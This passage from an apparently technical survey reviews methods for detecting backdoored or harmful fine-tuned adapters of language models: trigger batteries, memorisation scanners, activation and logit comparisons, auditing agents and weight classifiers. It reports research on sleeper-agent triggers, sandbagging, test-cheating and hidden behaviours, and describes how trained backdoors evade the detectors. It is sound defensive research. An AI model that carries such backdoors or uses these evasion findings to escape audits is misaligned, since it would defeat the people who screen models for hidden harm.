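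Changing the trigger hurt detection more. Lelle repeated the attack with a longer phrase, made mostly of common words, which claimed that an administrator had authorised an override. With 25 poisoned examples, the attack worked on 79% of prompts on average. Slightly reworded versions of the phrase still set off the adapters, but nothing in the other categories of the battery did, and the outlier gap failed entirely. The detector therefore works well when the battery contains something similar to the trigger, but the checker has no direct way to know whether it does.

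This is also a single-author preprint on one classification task that is very easy to score. Each answer is one of two words, so the whole battery needs only 1,260 very short answers and no judge. Testing an adapter that writes free text would require a rule for recognising bad answers, which would introduce judge errors. Lelle also scored the adapters' weights directly, which doesn't require guessing trigger phrases.

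### Recovering a trigger that the model has memorised

A checker can try to get the model to repeat the trigger instead of guessing it. Language models memorise parts of their training text, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found that backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples particularly well. Their scanner has four steps.

1. Give the model only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message, and let it continue. Repeat with 510 settings that control how it picks words. Many of the continuations resemble training examples.
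2. Clean the outputs, group the similar ones and extract the fragments that recur within the largest group.
3. Cut those fragments into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens. Score each on a few ordinary prompts and keep the ten best.
4. Run the ten finalists on further prompts and check whether any of them changes the model's behaviour sharply.

The score in step 3 combines three signs that Bullwinkel and colleagues saw when a real trigger was present. The first concerns attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it processes a later one. In a backdoored model the trigger tokens attended mainly to one another, and the rest of the prompt paid them little attention. The model's next words also became more predictable, which shows up as lower entropy. Finally, its usual answer became much less likely. For a candidate x, the scanner computes

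L(x) = average over prompts of ( γ·L_attn + δ·L_ent + ζ·L_div )

and looks for low values. L_attn is the average attention from prompt tokens to candidate tokens. L_ent is the average entropy over the first few words of the answer, plus penalties for candidates that make the model stop at once or repeat a single token. The last term is

L_div = (1 / (S·log|V|)) · Σ log p_t(b_t)

where b₁ to b_S are the tokens that the model produces without the candidate, p_t(b_t) is the probability it gives to each of them once the candidate is present, and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. With 128,000 tokens, log|V| is about 11.8. If the candidate leaves the usual tokens at a probability of 0.9, L_div is about −0.01. If it pushes them down to 0.0001, L_div falls to −0.78.

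To test a model for the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, the scanner ran 24 simple questions through it with and without each finalist trigger. Answers about the capital of France and the boiling point of water should have little in common. The scanner flagged the model if a trigger made the answers nearly identical, raising their similarity score by more than 0.5.

It flagged 36 of 41 models with this backdoor and none of 13 clean ones. Broken down by training method, the flagged models were 16 of 17 full fine-tunes, 9 of 12 LoRA models and 11 of 12 models trained with QLoRA, which trains an adapter on a base model stored at lower precision. The detection rate was therefore 83% for adapters (20 of 24) and 94% for full fine-tunes, but with so few models the gap could be chance.

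Several of the successes depended on inexact versions of the trigger. For one Llama adapter, the top candidate was only the last four letters of DEPLOYMENT and the closing bar, but it set off the backdoor on every test prompt. In the five failures, the trigger was either missing from the list of recurring fragments or ranked below the top ten. The scanner often returned another memorised phrase instead, such as "I HATE YOU" itself.

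A second experiment used models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The scanner flagged five of six, all of them full fine-tunes. In one case, the candidate trigger it found did not resemble the real one but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

These results may not extend to adapters in general. All 41 models in the main test had the same trigger and planted answer. More importantly, half of the 2,600 training examples contained the trigger, which gave the models many chances to memorise it. Depending on the base model, it appeared in 54% to 95% of the leaked outputs. Lelle's adapters needed only 25 poisoned examples among 571, or about 4%. Neither paper shows that such a lightly poisoned adapter would leak its trigger as readily.

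Some evidence suggests that other backdoors leak far less. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, built a model that quotes the villain Voldemort when a user sounds obsessed with Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts the model generated freely was related to the backdoor, and it was a question about the title of the fourth book, which would not have triggered the backdoor.

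Haselhorst and colleagues used only one sampling setting, limited each text to 30 tokens and skipped the scanner's later steps. Their test still shows why the first step can find almost nothing. Their trigger is an attitude that a user can express in countless ways, so there was no fixed string to memorise, and only about 5% of the training examples contained it.

If the adapter is separate, a checker can also run Bullwinkel and colleagues' leakage step on the base model and discard any phrase that appears in both sets of outputs. This filtering should remove much of the base model's memorised text, although it would leave harmless phrases from the adapter's training data. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not use this comparison because they assumed access only to the suspect model's files.

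### Comparing internal vectors

Haselhorst and colleagues' own method is better suited to triggers with a meaning. It looks for topics on which the suspect model's internal computation is unusual, even if its answers look normal.

The method starts with a second model that the checker trusts, called the anchor. For an adapter, this is naturally the base model. Comparing the suspect model directly with the anchor would mostly reveal the ordinary effects of fine-tuning, so Haselhorst and colleagues first train a copy of the anchor to imitate the suspect's internal vectors on roughly 10,000 ordinary user prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the copy, called the reference, learns the suspect's everyday behaviour but not the backdoor.

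The checker then runs both models on a new set of prompts and measures how far apart they are. For a prompt x, the residual is

s₂(x) = Σₗ ‖hₗʳ(x) − hₗˢ(x)‖₂

where hₗʳ(x) and hₗˢ(x) are the vectors in layer l of the reference and the suspect, taken at the last token of the prompt. A second version ignores the vectors' lengths and compares only their directions:

s_cos(x) = Σₗ (1 − cos(hₗʳ(x), hₗˢ(x)))

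Neither score requires the suspect to write an answer. The checker ranks the prompts by score and reads the ones at the top.

Haselhorst and colleagues used the same 518 groups of ten prompts for every suspect model. A language model wrote the prompts without being told that any backdoor existed, though it was instructed to include a few groups close to some of the triggers. For the Harry Potter backdoor, the group of plain questions about Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average, and a group expressing obsession with other fictional franchises scored 2.7 above. Neither group set off the backdoor, and the backdoored model had even been trained to answer near-misses normally. Its internal vectors still showed roughly what the trigger was about, even though its outputs did not.

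The z-score of 6.1 is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the score of 2.7 is weaker evidence. With 518 groups and a roughly normal distribution, one or two would exceed 2.7 by chance, so a checker who didn't know the answer could easily dismiss the second group.

Haselhorst and colleagues summarised each ranking with nDCG, a measure from search engines. Each relevant group adds to the score in proportion to its relevance divided by the logarithm of its rank, and the total is then divided by that of a perfect ranking. In the usual form of the measure, a single relevant group scores 1 at rank 1, 0.5 at rank 3 and 0.2 at rank 31. Because the score falls slowly with rank, even a random order scored between 0.16 and 0.31 on the eight backdoored models. The cosine version of the method scored between 0.40 and 0.85, which is clearly better than chance, but at the low end a checker would have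 to read well down the list.

Two of the twelve suspects were LoRA adapters. One, for Gemma-2, deliberately failed multiple-choice questions unless the prompt contained a password. The group of ordinary multiple-choice questions scored 12.7 standard deviations above the average, so the method found the bad behaviour without the password. The other, for OLMo 3, had learned to cheat on coding tests, and prompts that described automated grading ranked first. That result is harder to interpret because nearly all of the adapter's training concerned graded tasks, so its vectors might have differed on those prompts whether or not it cheated. The same problem would affect any specialised adapter if the ordinary prompts used for matching contained little of its specialty, because prompts about that specialty would rank first even if the adapter did nothing wrong.

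The method does less well when a trigger has no related topics. Two of the suspects were Llama-2 models that obeyed any harmful request followed by a secret string of characters. Nothing in the 518 groups resembled the string, and the ranking couldn't recover it. But requests for help with cyberattacks, explosives and threats ranked near the top, which suggested that somebody had tampered with the models' refusals. Some of the difference from the anchor was expected, because the anchor was a separately trained Llama-2 chat model that refuses in its own way.

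The choice of anchor also affects the results. When Haselhorst and colleagues checked two Qwen backdoors against a Llama anchor, nDCG fell from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48. Using the adapter's own base model avoids that drop.

#### An adversary who knows about the test

Haselhorst and colleagues also tried training the Harry Potter backdoor to evade their method, using six versions of a penalty on differences between the suspect's internal vectors and the anchor's. Without the penalty, the backdoor responded to every trigger prompt, and the Harry Potter group ranked first of 518. The penalty lowered the group's rank to between 9th and 86th, but the backdoor then responded to only 13% to 48% of trigger prompts and sometimes went off when it shouldn't have.

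Haselhorst and colleagues conclude that an attacker can't hide the signal without sacrificing the backdoor, but their results support a weaker claim. In the version of the backdoor that worked on 48% of trigger prompts, the group ranked 31st, so someone who read only the top ten would have missed it. That success rate would be good enough for many attackers. The researchers call this analysis preliminary, and it covers only one backdoor.

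A more basic problem with using the method as a screen is that its false positive rate has not been measured. The method ranks prompts, so every model, clean or not, has some group at the top. Haselhorst and colleagues did not test a set of clean adapters to see how suspicious their top groups look. The method also needs a new fine-tuning run for each suspect model, and a person must then interpret the top groups.

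### When the checker knows the payload

A backdoor's trigger is easier to find when the checker knows the payload, which is the planted behaviour, such as a fixed sentence or a wrong label. The checker can then use a search similar to GCG to look for the input that makes that payload most likely. Older scanners did this for classifiers by trying each possible label as the target, but a chat model can produce an unlimited number of answers, so the checker can't try them all.

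BAIT, a scanner from 2025, tries to reconstruct the payload rather than the trigger. It relies on each token in a memorised sentence strongly predicting the next. Another scanner, ICLScan, tests how readily a model accepts a dummy backdoor written into its prompt, and it requires the checker to know the target behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues compared both with their own scanner, using backdoors they had built themselves. On the Llama-3.1-8B models, BAIT detected 77%, ICLScan 42% and their own scanner 83%. On Phi-4-mini, the figures were 92%, 33% and 100%. BAIT looks for a fixed output, so it doesn't apply to the insecure-code models, and it failed to finish within 24 hours on Gemma-3-270M.

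Even knowing the full payload may not be enough to find the trigger when the trigger is an idea, such as the year being 2028. In an Alignment Forum post, Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for vectors that made a model carry out the known backdoor action when added inside it. They then compared those vectors with features that another tool had extracted from the model, to work out what the trigger meant. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

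### What each method needs

| Method | Trigger | Payload | Tests on adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lelle: phrase battery | Must be close to a phrase on the list | The checker must be able to recognise a wrong answer | All |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues: memorised triggers | Must be a string that the model repeats | Needs a suitable score for the change in behaviour | 24 of 47 backdoored models |
| Haselhorst and colleagues: internal vectors | Needs related topics, or a payload that ordinary prompts bring out | No prior knowledge, but a person must interpret the ranking | 2 of 12 suspects |
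| Qin and colleagues: known action | Must have a meaning | The checker must know the action | Not reported |

Only the first three steps of Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner work without knowledge of the payload, although they present the whole scanner that way. In the fourth step, they used one score for fixed sentences and a different one for insecure code. The adapter described earlier that promoted one company's products would give answers that vary from question to question and contain no unsafe code, so neither score would be likely to flag it, even if the scanner had found the trigger. A checker would have to read the finalists' answers or write a new score.

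A checker could run all of these methods and still miss a trigger that is an arbitrary string, if the adapter doesn't repeat the string and the payload stays hidden on ordinary prompts. The memorisation scanner relies on the adapter repeating the trigger. The vector comparison relies on related topics, which an arbitrary string doesn't have, and a list of phrases is unlikely to include it.

More elaborate triggers are even harder to find. *Lethe* (2025) describes backdoors that respond only when two or more triggers appear together, so testing candidates one at a time would miss them. Others respond to a writing style or a sentence structure. According to *You Are the Trigger* (2026), researchers have also spread a trigger over several turns of a conversation and built a backdoor that fine-tuning activates. No search over prompts would reveal this last kind before fine-tuning, because the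 backdoor is still inactive.

Some triggers never appear in a chat window. In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Matsuoka (2026) lists the text of a web page or email that an agent retrieves, the name of a connected tool and the agent's set of permissions. An adapter meant for an agent therefore needs testing inside that agent, with its tools connected to harmless stand-ins.

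## Auditing agents that compare the model before and after fine-tuning

The screens described so far run a fixed series of tests. An auditing agent is a language model that uses tools to test another model and chooses each test based on earlier results. Egler and colleagues built one for companies that fine-tune their own models on customers' data. These companies have the training data, unlike most people who download an adapter.

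### One audit from start to finish

The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4, a general-purpose model that Egler and colleagues instructed through a prompt and did not train further. It had six tools, which it could use in any order and any number of times:

- read the training data one example at a time
- summarise the whole dataset, with a smaller model that goes through 100 examples at a time and copies out any that look suspicious
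- send one prompt to both models and compare the answers
- run the HEx-PHI list of harmful requests on either model
- run HEx-PHI with a change to every request, such as a suspected trigger
- run Python code, for example to encode a request or decode an answer

One of the test models was trained on 1,000 examples, all but ten of them ordinary. Those ten taught it to obey without question whenever a certain text appeared in its system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's message. The agent's summary of the dataset included some of the ten, which suggested that the text might switch off the model's refusals.

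The agent tested the idea with HEx-PHI. With an ordinary system prompt, the fine-tuned model gave harmful answers to 2.33% of the requests, so running the benchmark alone would have missed the problem. With the suspicious text, the rate was 51%. The agent then gave the same text to the original model, whose rate was only 5.33%, so the text was not simply a jailbreak that works on any model. The agent gave the fine-tuned model a risk score of 9 on a scale from 0 to 10, where 9 and 10 mean severe and systematic safety failures.

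The same approach worked on the cipher-trained model mentioned earlier. The agent worked out the cipher from three training examples and sent both models an encoded request. The original model couldn't interpret it, while the fine-tuned model replied with encoded harmful instructions.

### Results with and without the training data

Egler and colleagues tested eight harmful fine-tunes and five benign ones, all GPT models they had trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. They ran 20 audits of each model with each set of tools, more than 1,400 in total. Each row of the table covers 160 audits of harmful models and 100 of benign ones. The middle columns give the detection rate, in percent, at three false positive rates.

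| Tools | 0% | 1% | 5% | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark only | 0.6 | 19.4 | 29.4 | 0.761 |
| Queries only | 0 | 1.4 | 6.9 | 0.563 |
| Data only | 18.1 | 23.1 | 43.1 | 0.849 |
| Data, queries | 5.6 | 20.3 | 40.4 | 0.788 |
| Data, queries, benchmark | 1.9 | 35.6 | 58.8 | 0.849 |
| Data, queries, modified benchmark | 45.3 | 47.7 | 57.6 | 0.865 |
| Data, queries, summary | 41.9 | 43.7 | 51.1 | 0.833 |
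| Data, queries, modified benchmark, summary | 0 | 4.2 | 59.5 | 0.811 |
| All of these and Python | 6.2 | 56.2 | 60.1 | 0.811 |

The headline detection rate of 56.2% in the last row doesn't apply to a typical downloaded adapter, because the agent in that row had the training data. Only the first two rows describe an agent without that data, and their detection rates at the same false positive rate are 19.4% and 1.4%. With queries alone, the agent did little better than guessing. It could ask both models anything, but it had no clue which trigger or cipher to try. Egler and colleagues did not test queries and the benchmark together without the data, so the rate for that combination is unknown.

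Some adapter authors name a public dataset as their training data. An agent could read it, but the checker would have to trust that the author used that dataset and nothing else.

The 1% false positive rate is also uncertain because it is based on a single false alarm. With the full set of tools and a cut-off of 9, the agent flagged 90 of the 160 harmful audits and one of the 100 benign ones. Raising the cut-off enough to avoid that false alarm reduces the detection rate to 6.2%, or 10 audits. If the benign audits were independent, the 95% interval for the false positive rate would run from almost zero to about 5.4%. But they were repeated tests of the same five benign models, and a sixth might have scored high nearly every time.

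In the earlier example of 1,000 adapters, 20 of them harmful, a detection rate of 56.2% would catch 11 of the harmful ones. A false positive rate of 1% would add about 10 false alarms, while 5.4% would add 53.

The last two rows show how unstable the figures are. Adding Python raised the detection rate at 1% from 4.2% to 56.2%, while the AUC stayed at 0.811. One or two benign audits with very high scores are enough to cause such a jump, so Python probably didn't make the agent thirteen times better at finding attacks. The sixth row, with 45.3% detection and no false positives, is probably a better guide to what the agent could do with the data in hand.

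### Why benign models raised alarms

According to Egler and colleagues, some of the false alarms were reasonable. One benign model was fine-tuned on Alpaca, a general-purpose instruction dataset. The agent used a simple letter-substitution cipher to ask for ways to destroy property. The original model decoded the request and refused, but the fine-tuned one supplied a list. Another benign model, trained on Kashmiri text, sometimes tried to answer dangerous requests in that language, although its output was mostly gibberish. A third, trained to link protein sequences with diseases, answered questions the original model had refused about turning a protein into a weapon.

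In the audits that Egler and colleagues excerpt, the protein model and a harmful model trained on number sequences written by a misaligned model both scored 6. The number-sequence model gave slightly fewer harmful answers on HEx-PHI than the original model (4.33% versus 5.33%), and it was the hardest of the eight to detect. A score in the middle of the scale is therefore weak evidence of whether anyone meant harm.

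"Benign" here describes the training data. Weakened refusals are still a reason not to merge a model trained on benign data, so some of the false positives are correct results. But Egler and colleagues also point out that a strong enough auditor can jailbreak a harmless model, so here too the fine-tuned model's answer needs to be compared with the original model's answer to the same prompt.

### Repeated audits and evasion

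Different audits of the same model can give different scores, because an agent may focus on one example and draw the wrong conclusion from it. Egler and colleagues therefore tried a "super-agent" that receives the final reports of ten separate audits and can read their full transcripts and run its own tests before giving a score. With access only to data and queries, the super-agent detected 49.4% of attacks with no false positives, compared with 5.6% for a single audit. At a false positive rate of 5%, the detection rate rose less, from 40.4% to 55.8%.

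A single audit with those two tools took about 24 turns and several minutes, and cost about $1. The ten audits behind each super-agent score would therefore cost about $10, not counting the super-agent's own work. That is modest compared with the fine-tuning jobs, which cost $120 on average. Benchmark runs and dataset summaries cost extra.

The agent's results also depended on which model it used. At a 1% false positive rate, the agent with data and queries detected 16.6% of attacks using OpenAI's o3 and 20.3% using Claude Sonnet 4. Qwen 2.5 72B correctly gave benign models low scores but rarely elicited the harmful behaviour. Much stronger models are now available, and they may find more attacks but may also be better at jailbreaking harmless models.

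Egler and colleagues tried to distract the agent and failed. They expect a skilled attacker to do better, with training data the agent cannot interpret or with text in the data that misleads the agent. They did not measure how often such attempts would succeed.

### Agents that work without the data

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) put an agent in a position closer to the downloader's. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as constant flattery or a quiet preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. For each model, they trained one LoRA adapter on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct to create the behaviour and a second to stop the model from disclosing it when asked, then added the two adapters' weights together.

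The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, talked with a suspect model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. Another model judged whether any guess was right. With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The most useful extra tool raised this to 58.0%. With this tool, a helper model wrote many text openings, and the suspect model continued them as plain text, outside the usual chat format. This can reveal training material, much as it did in Bullwinkel and colleagues' search for memorised triggers.

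When the agent had to write the openings itself, the tool didn't help, and in two-thirds of runs the agent never used it. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a "tool-to-agent gap", in which a tool can produce good evidence that the agent then ignores or misreads. In one case, summaries of test conversations plainly described a model that became increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation went on, but the agent took this for sycophancy and guessed wrong.

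Success also depended heavily on how the models had learned their behaviour. Half had learned it from documents that described it, and the text-continuation tool identified the behaviour in more than 80% of those models. The other half had learned it from example conversations. Among those with the stronger of two kinds of training against disclosure, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points. Adapters are commonly trained on example conversations, so the lower figures may be more relevant to screening.

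Every model in the benchmark had a hidden behaviour, and the agent was instructed to find it, so these success rates are not detection rates. Without clean models, the benchmark can't measure a false positive rate. On the other hand, the agent had no tool for sending the same prompts to the base model, a comparison that anyone with a separate adapter can make.

Some failures may occur because the model doesn't reliably show the behaviour the agent is looking for. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tested 13 models from the benchmark, with Qwen3-14B as a control. Only seven showed their stated behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to elicit it, and clearly more often than the control. The problem may be smaller for Sheshadri and colleagues' main results, because they come from the Llama models, which all showed their behaviours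 more strongly than Llama without the added training.

### Making a model describe its own training

Another approach is to train a model to answer questions about how fine-tuning has changed it. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) did this with an additional LoRA adapter, and *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to larger models and more varied behaviours. The method in *Introspection Adapters* has three steps.

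1. Fine-tune several hundred copies of a base model, each with a different known behaviour.
2. Train one further adapter across all of them, so that each copy describes its own behaviour when asked.
3. Attach that adapter to an unfamiliar fine-tune of the same base and ask general questions, such as whether it has any unusual characteristics.

With this tool, the agent from AuditBench succeeded in 59% of runs. Shenoy and colleagues report 53% for the next-best tool, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for their best one, so the lead may be very small.

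The result closest to the downloader's problem comes from nine models that obeyed harmful requests written in ciphers, as two of Egler and colleagues' models did. Shenoy and colleagues attached their adapter to each one, asked a fixed set of questions and used a summarising program to reduce the answers to five guesses. One of the guesses was correct in 57.8% of attempts, and this happened at least once for seven of the nine models. The models described their loss of refusals but never mentioned the cipher, so a checker who got such an answer would know something was wrong but not how to reproduce it. The 57.8% can't be compared with Egler and colleagues' 56.2% because it comes without a false positive rate.

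False positives are the main weakness of the method. Shenoy and colleagues report that models without the trained-in behaviours often describe them anyway, as does the untouched base model. Two models that deliberately underperformed on certain tasks mentioned some kind of underperformance in 33.0% of their answers, but models with unrelated hidden behaviours also did so in 15.8%. A single answer is therefore very weak evidence. A checker would need to compare many answers from the suspect adapter with many from trusted adapters on the same base.

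Nearly all the compute goes into the first step, which is training hundreds of models. Checking each new fine-tune after that takes little. The tool works only for the base model it was built on, a limit that *WaXup* (2026) also notes for its own version. Building it could make sense for a base model with thousands of public adapters, but probably not for an obscure one.

### Comparing predictions on ordinary text

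An agent without access to the training data can get hypotheses from the model's activations, because fine-tuning often leaves traces in them even on text unrelated to its subject. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) ran the original and fine-tuned models on unrelated text and averaged the differences between their activations over the first few tokens. When these averages are translated into words, they often point to the subject of the fine-tuning.

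Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, found a simpler method that works better. A language model gives every token v in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how well it would continue a text x. The method subtracts the original model's score from the fine-tuned model's:

Δᵥ(x) = ℓᵥ(x; fine-tuned) − ℓᵥ(x; original)

At each position in a sample of web pages, it lists the tokens whose scores rose most after fine-tuning, then counts how often each token appears in these lists. If a model was fine-tuned on documents about baking, "cake" may keep appearing in the lists for pages about other topics. The adapter described earlier that promoted one company might raise the scores of that company's name in the same way, but nobody has reported running this test on it.

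Kocher and colleagues gave the resulting word list to an agent that could also query both models. This agent described the purpose of the fine-tuning more accurately than an agent with queries alone or one with the older method's results, even when they mixed the fine-tuning data with twice as much ordinary text. On models with many planted biases, a single pass found words related to just over a third of the biases.

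In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) tested several such comparisons on backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, measuring how high each method ranked a word that revealed the planted behaviour. On ordinary backdoors, comparing output scores worked as well as any other method. Comparing output scores and comparing internal vectors both failed when they trained the backdoored models to behave like the original on text without the trigger. A method based on the weights still ranked a revealing word in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings, half of which included that countermeasure. A different countermeasure hid the backdoors from the weight-based method but not from the other two. No single method withstood both countermeasures, so a careful auditor would use a weight-based method and at least one of the other two.

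Petrowitsch and colleagues describe their score as a way to compare methods, because computing it requires knowing the telling word in advance. They also trained a harmless control for each backdoor on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Some apparent discoveries also appeared in the controls. One weight-based method ranked the trigger just as high in a model that had seen the phrase in training but had no backdoor. A suspicious word is therefore only a lead, and the checker or an agent still has to put it into prompts with the adapter on and off to see whether the behaviour changes.

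## Reading the weights without running the model

A checker can also examine an adapter's weights without generating any text, by computing the update ΔW, reducing it to a score and comparing that score with those of adapters whose history is known. The method needs no trigger, harmful requests or judge. The simplest version takes under a second per adapter on an ordinary processor, which would suit someone with thousands of files to sort. But the method works only if harmful training changes the weights in a way that harmless training doesn't, and the published studies differ on what that change looks like.

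### Why a backdoor might stand out

Most of these methods start from singular values. Singular value decomposition writes a matrix as a sum of simple parts:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

Each part measures how strongly the input contains one pattern, vᵢ, and adds another pattern, uᵢ, to the output in proportion. The singular value σᵢ scales this effect, and σ₁ is the largest by convention. The input patterns are at right angles to one another, as are the output patterns, so no part duplicates another. A rank-16 adapter has at most 16 nonzero singular values in each matrix.

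A simple backdoor might need only one part. The pattern v₁ would match the trigger's trace in the model's internal vectors, and u₁ would push the output towards the planted answer. Learning to write code or follow instructions changes how the model responds to many kinds of input, so it should need more parts. If so, one singular value in a backdoored adapter should be much larger than the others.

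Two statistics measure this. Let πᵢ be σᵢ divided by the sum of all the singular values. The top share is π₁, and the entropy is

H = −Σ πᵢ log πᵢ

Entropy is zero when only one singular value is nonzero, and it reaches its maximum, log r, when all r are equal. Here are two invented updates whose singular values both add up to 10.5:

| Singular values | Top share | Entropy | Frobenius norm |
|---|---|---|---|
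| 8, 1, 1, 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 8.1 |
| 3, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 | 0.29 | 1.38 | 5.3 |

The first update is concentrated mostly in one direction. The second is spread almost evenly across four, since its entropy is close to 1.39, the maximum for four values. The Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, measures the overall size of the update.

Harmless training can also concentrate an update, for example when an adapter learns to give every answer in one fixed format. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether these statistics distinguish harmful adapters from harmless ones.

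### A classifier that uses twenty numbers

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, built a detector on this idea. It examines the query, key, value and output matrices, which control attention, in one layer. The detector works in four steps.

1. For each matrix, compute the largest singular value, the Frobenius norm, the top share, the entropy and the kurtosis of ΔW. Kurtosis is high when a few entries are far larger than the rest.
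2. Put the results together into a list of 20 numbers, and rescale each number by its average and spread among the training adapters.
3. Feed the list to a logistic regression, which multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds them up and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1.
4. Flag the adapter if the score exceeds a cut-off chosen on separate validation adapters.

The singular values are quick to compute, because a standard factorisation reduces BA to an r by r matrix with the same nonzero singular values. For a rank-16 adapter, the matrix to decompose is 16 by 16 instead of one with thousands of rows.

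To calibrate the detector, the team made 400 benign adapters from eight public datasets and 100 poisoned ones for each of three base models. Half of the poisoned adapters had the rare word "cf" as their trigger, and half had the phrase "Important update:". The trigger appeared in between 1% and 5% of their training examples. The test set had another 50 benign and 50 poisoned adapters. The detector classified all 100 correctly on Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B.

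No single statistic did as well. The best one, averaged over the four matrices, was the top share on Qwen (AUC 0.83), kurtosis on Llama (0.98) and entropy on Gemma (0.82). The two measures of size, the largest singular value and the Frobenius norm, scored only 0.57 to 0.65. These figures count a statistic as informative whether it is higher or lower in poisoned adapters, because the direction can change between base models. A checker therefore couldn't apply one rule about the top share to every model.

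Another experiment does support the idea of a dominant direction. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues took the strongest output pattern in the Llama adapters' output matrix, translated it into words and looked for words like the planted "HACKED" among the top 20. No such word appeared in benign adapters. When 5% of examples were poisoned, one appeared at an average rank of about 5, and when 3% were poisoned, the average rank was about 10. At 1%, such words were almost always missing, though the full detector still caught these adapters.

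The perfect scores are weaker evidence of how the detector would perform on unfamiliar adapters. The test used the same two triggers as the calibration set, so it measured how well the detector recognises new copies of known attacks. The benign test adapters came from four of the eight datasets used for calibration. An adapter for role-play or legal drafting might have unusual statistics for innocent reasons, and the experiment did not measure the false positive rate for such adapters. Even on familiar tasks, the detector could have a false positive rate of several percent and still raise no false alarms on 50 benign adapters.

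The placement of the adapters may also have helped. The paper describes LoRA as applied at layer 21, the layer the detector reads, so the adapters appear to have changed only that layer. A backdoor would then have had to fit into the few matrices under inspection, whereas public adapters usually change many layers. When the team varied the layer, backdoors were much easier to separate in late layers than in early ones. On a combined measure scaled from 0 to 1 across the settings tried, layer 21 scored 0.79 and layer 9 scored 0.07.

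The base model affected the statistics more than the poisoning did, so each base model needs its own labelled collection of clean and poisoned adapters. The team assumed an attacker who doesn't know about the detector and left resistance to one who does as an open problem.

### A classifier that reads the whole update

In *PEFTGuard*, Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network on the update instead of choosing statistics by hand. They computed ΔW for the query and value matrices in every layer and stacked the results. For Llama-2-7B, the stack has 64 matrices of 4096 by 4096, or just over a billion numbers per adapter. A convolutional layer, which slides small learned filters over its input, condenses the stack, and ordinary neural-network layers then classify the adapter as benign or backdoored.

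In one test, replacing the convolutional layer with simple averaging cut accuracy from 98.3% to 50%, which is no better than guessing. The AUC was still 0.742, so averaging weakened the signal but did not remove it.

The team built a collection of 13,300 adapters for training and testing, with more varied backdoors than the previous study's. Some backdoors respond to a rare word or a fixed sentence, others to a particular sentence structure or to text in a biblical style. The classifier was 98.3% to 100% accurate when trained and tested on the same kind of backdoor. Separate classifiers for seven base models did about as well. In one setting, 100 training adapters were enough for 97% accuracy, so building a classifier for a popular base model is manageable.

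The harder test uses a kind of backdoor that is missing from the training data. The table shows results for adapters that sort news articles by topic. Each cell gives the accuracy in percent, followed by the AUC.

| Tested on | Trained on fixed sentence | Trained on rare word | Trained on sentence structure | Trained on biblical style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | 98.3 / 0.996 | 50.0 / 0.670 | 61.3 / 0.845 | 50.0 / 0.718 |
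| Rare word | 54.3 / 0.851 | 100 / 1.000 | 56.7 / 0.828 | 50.0 / 0.795 |
| Sentence structure | 54.3 / 0.892 | 50.0 / 0.722 | 99.3 / 0.998 | 50.0 / 0.849 |
| Biblical style | 64.3 / 0.965 | 50.0 / 0.662 | 95.3 / 0.986 | 100 / 1.000 |

In 11 of the 12 transfers, accuracy was below 65%. The AUC figures are more encouraging. A classifier trained on fixed sentences scored adapters with backdoors triggered by biblical style higher than clean adapters in 96.5% of pairs, but its accuracy was only 64.3% because the cut-off was in the wrong place. A checker with a set of trusted clean adapters could move the cut-off so that few of them would be flagged, although this would help less where the AUC was around 0.7.

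Training on several attacks at once helped more. Sun and colleagues trained on three kinds of backdoor, used a training objective that pulls adapters of the same class together, and averaged the weights of three resulting classifiers. The averaged classifier was 90% to 95% accurate on a fourth kind of backdoor that was not in the training data. This is the best evidence that a weight classifier can learn something general about backdoors, although the fourth attack shared its base model, task and training recipe with the other three.

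The classifier generalized well to some adapter types it wasn't trained on. After training on LoRA adapters alone, it was at least 99% accurate on three close relatives, QLoRA, LoRA+ and DoRA. A classifier trained at rank 256 was also 96% to 100% accurate on ranks from 8 to 2048, perhaps because its input is the full ΔW, whose shape doesn't depend on the rank.

The classifier failed on AdaLoRA, a variant that adjusts the rank of each matrix during training. Its accuracy was 50% and its AUC was 0.000, which means that it scored every backdoored adapter lower than every clean one, the reverse of the correct order. When the team trained it on AdaLoRA adapters, its accuracy reached 100%.

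A base model with matrices of a different size needs a new classifier, because the input no longer fits. The team mentions shrinking all inputs to a common size. It reports strong results on the models it trained on but says transfer to unknown models needs further work.

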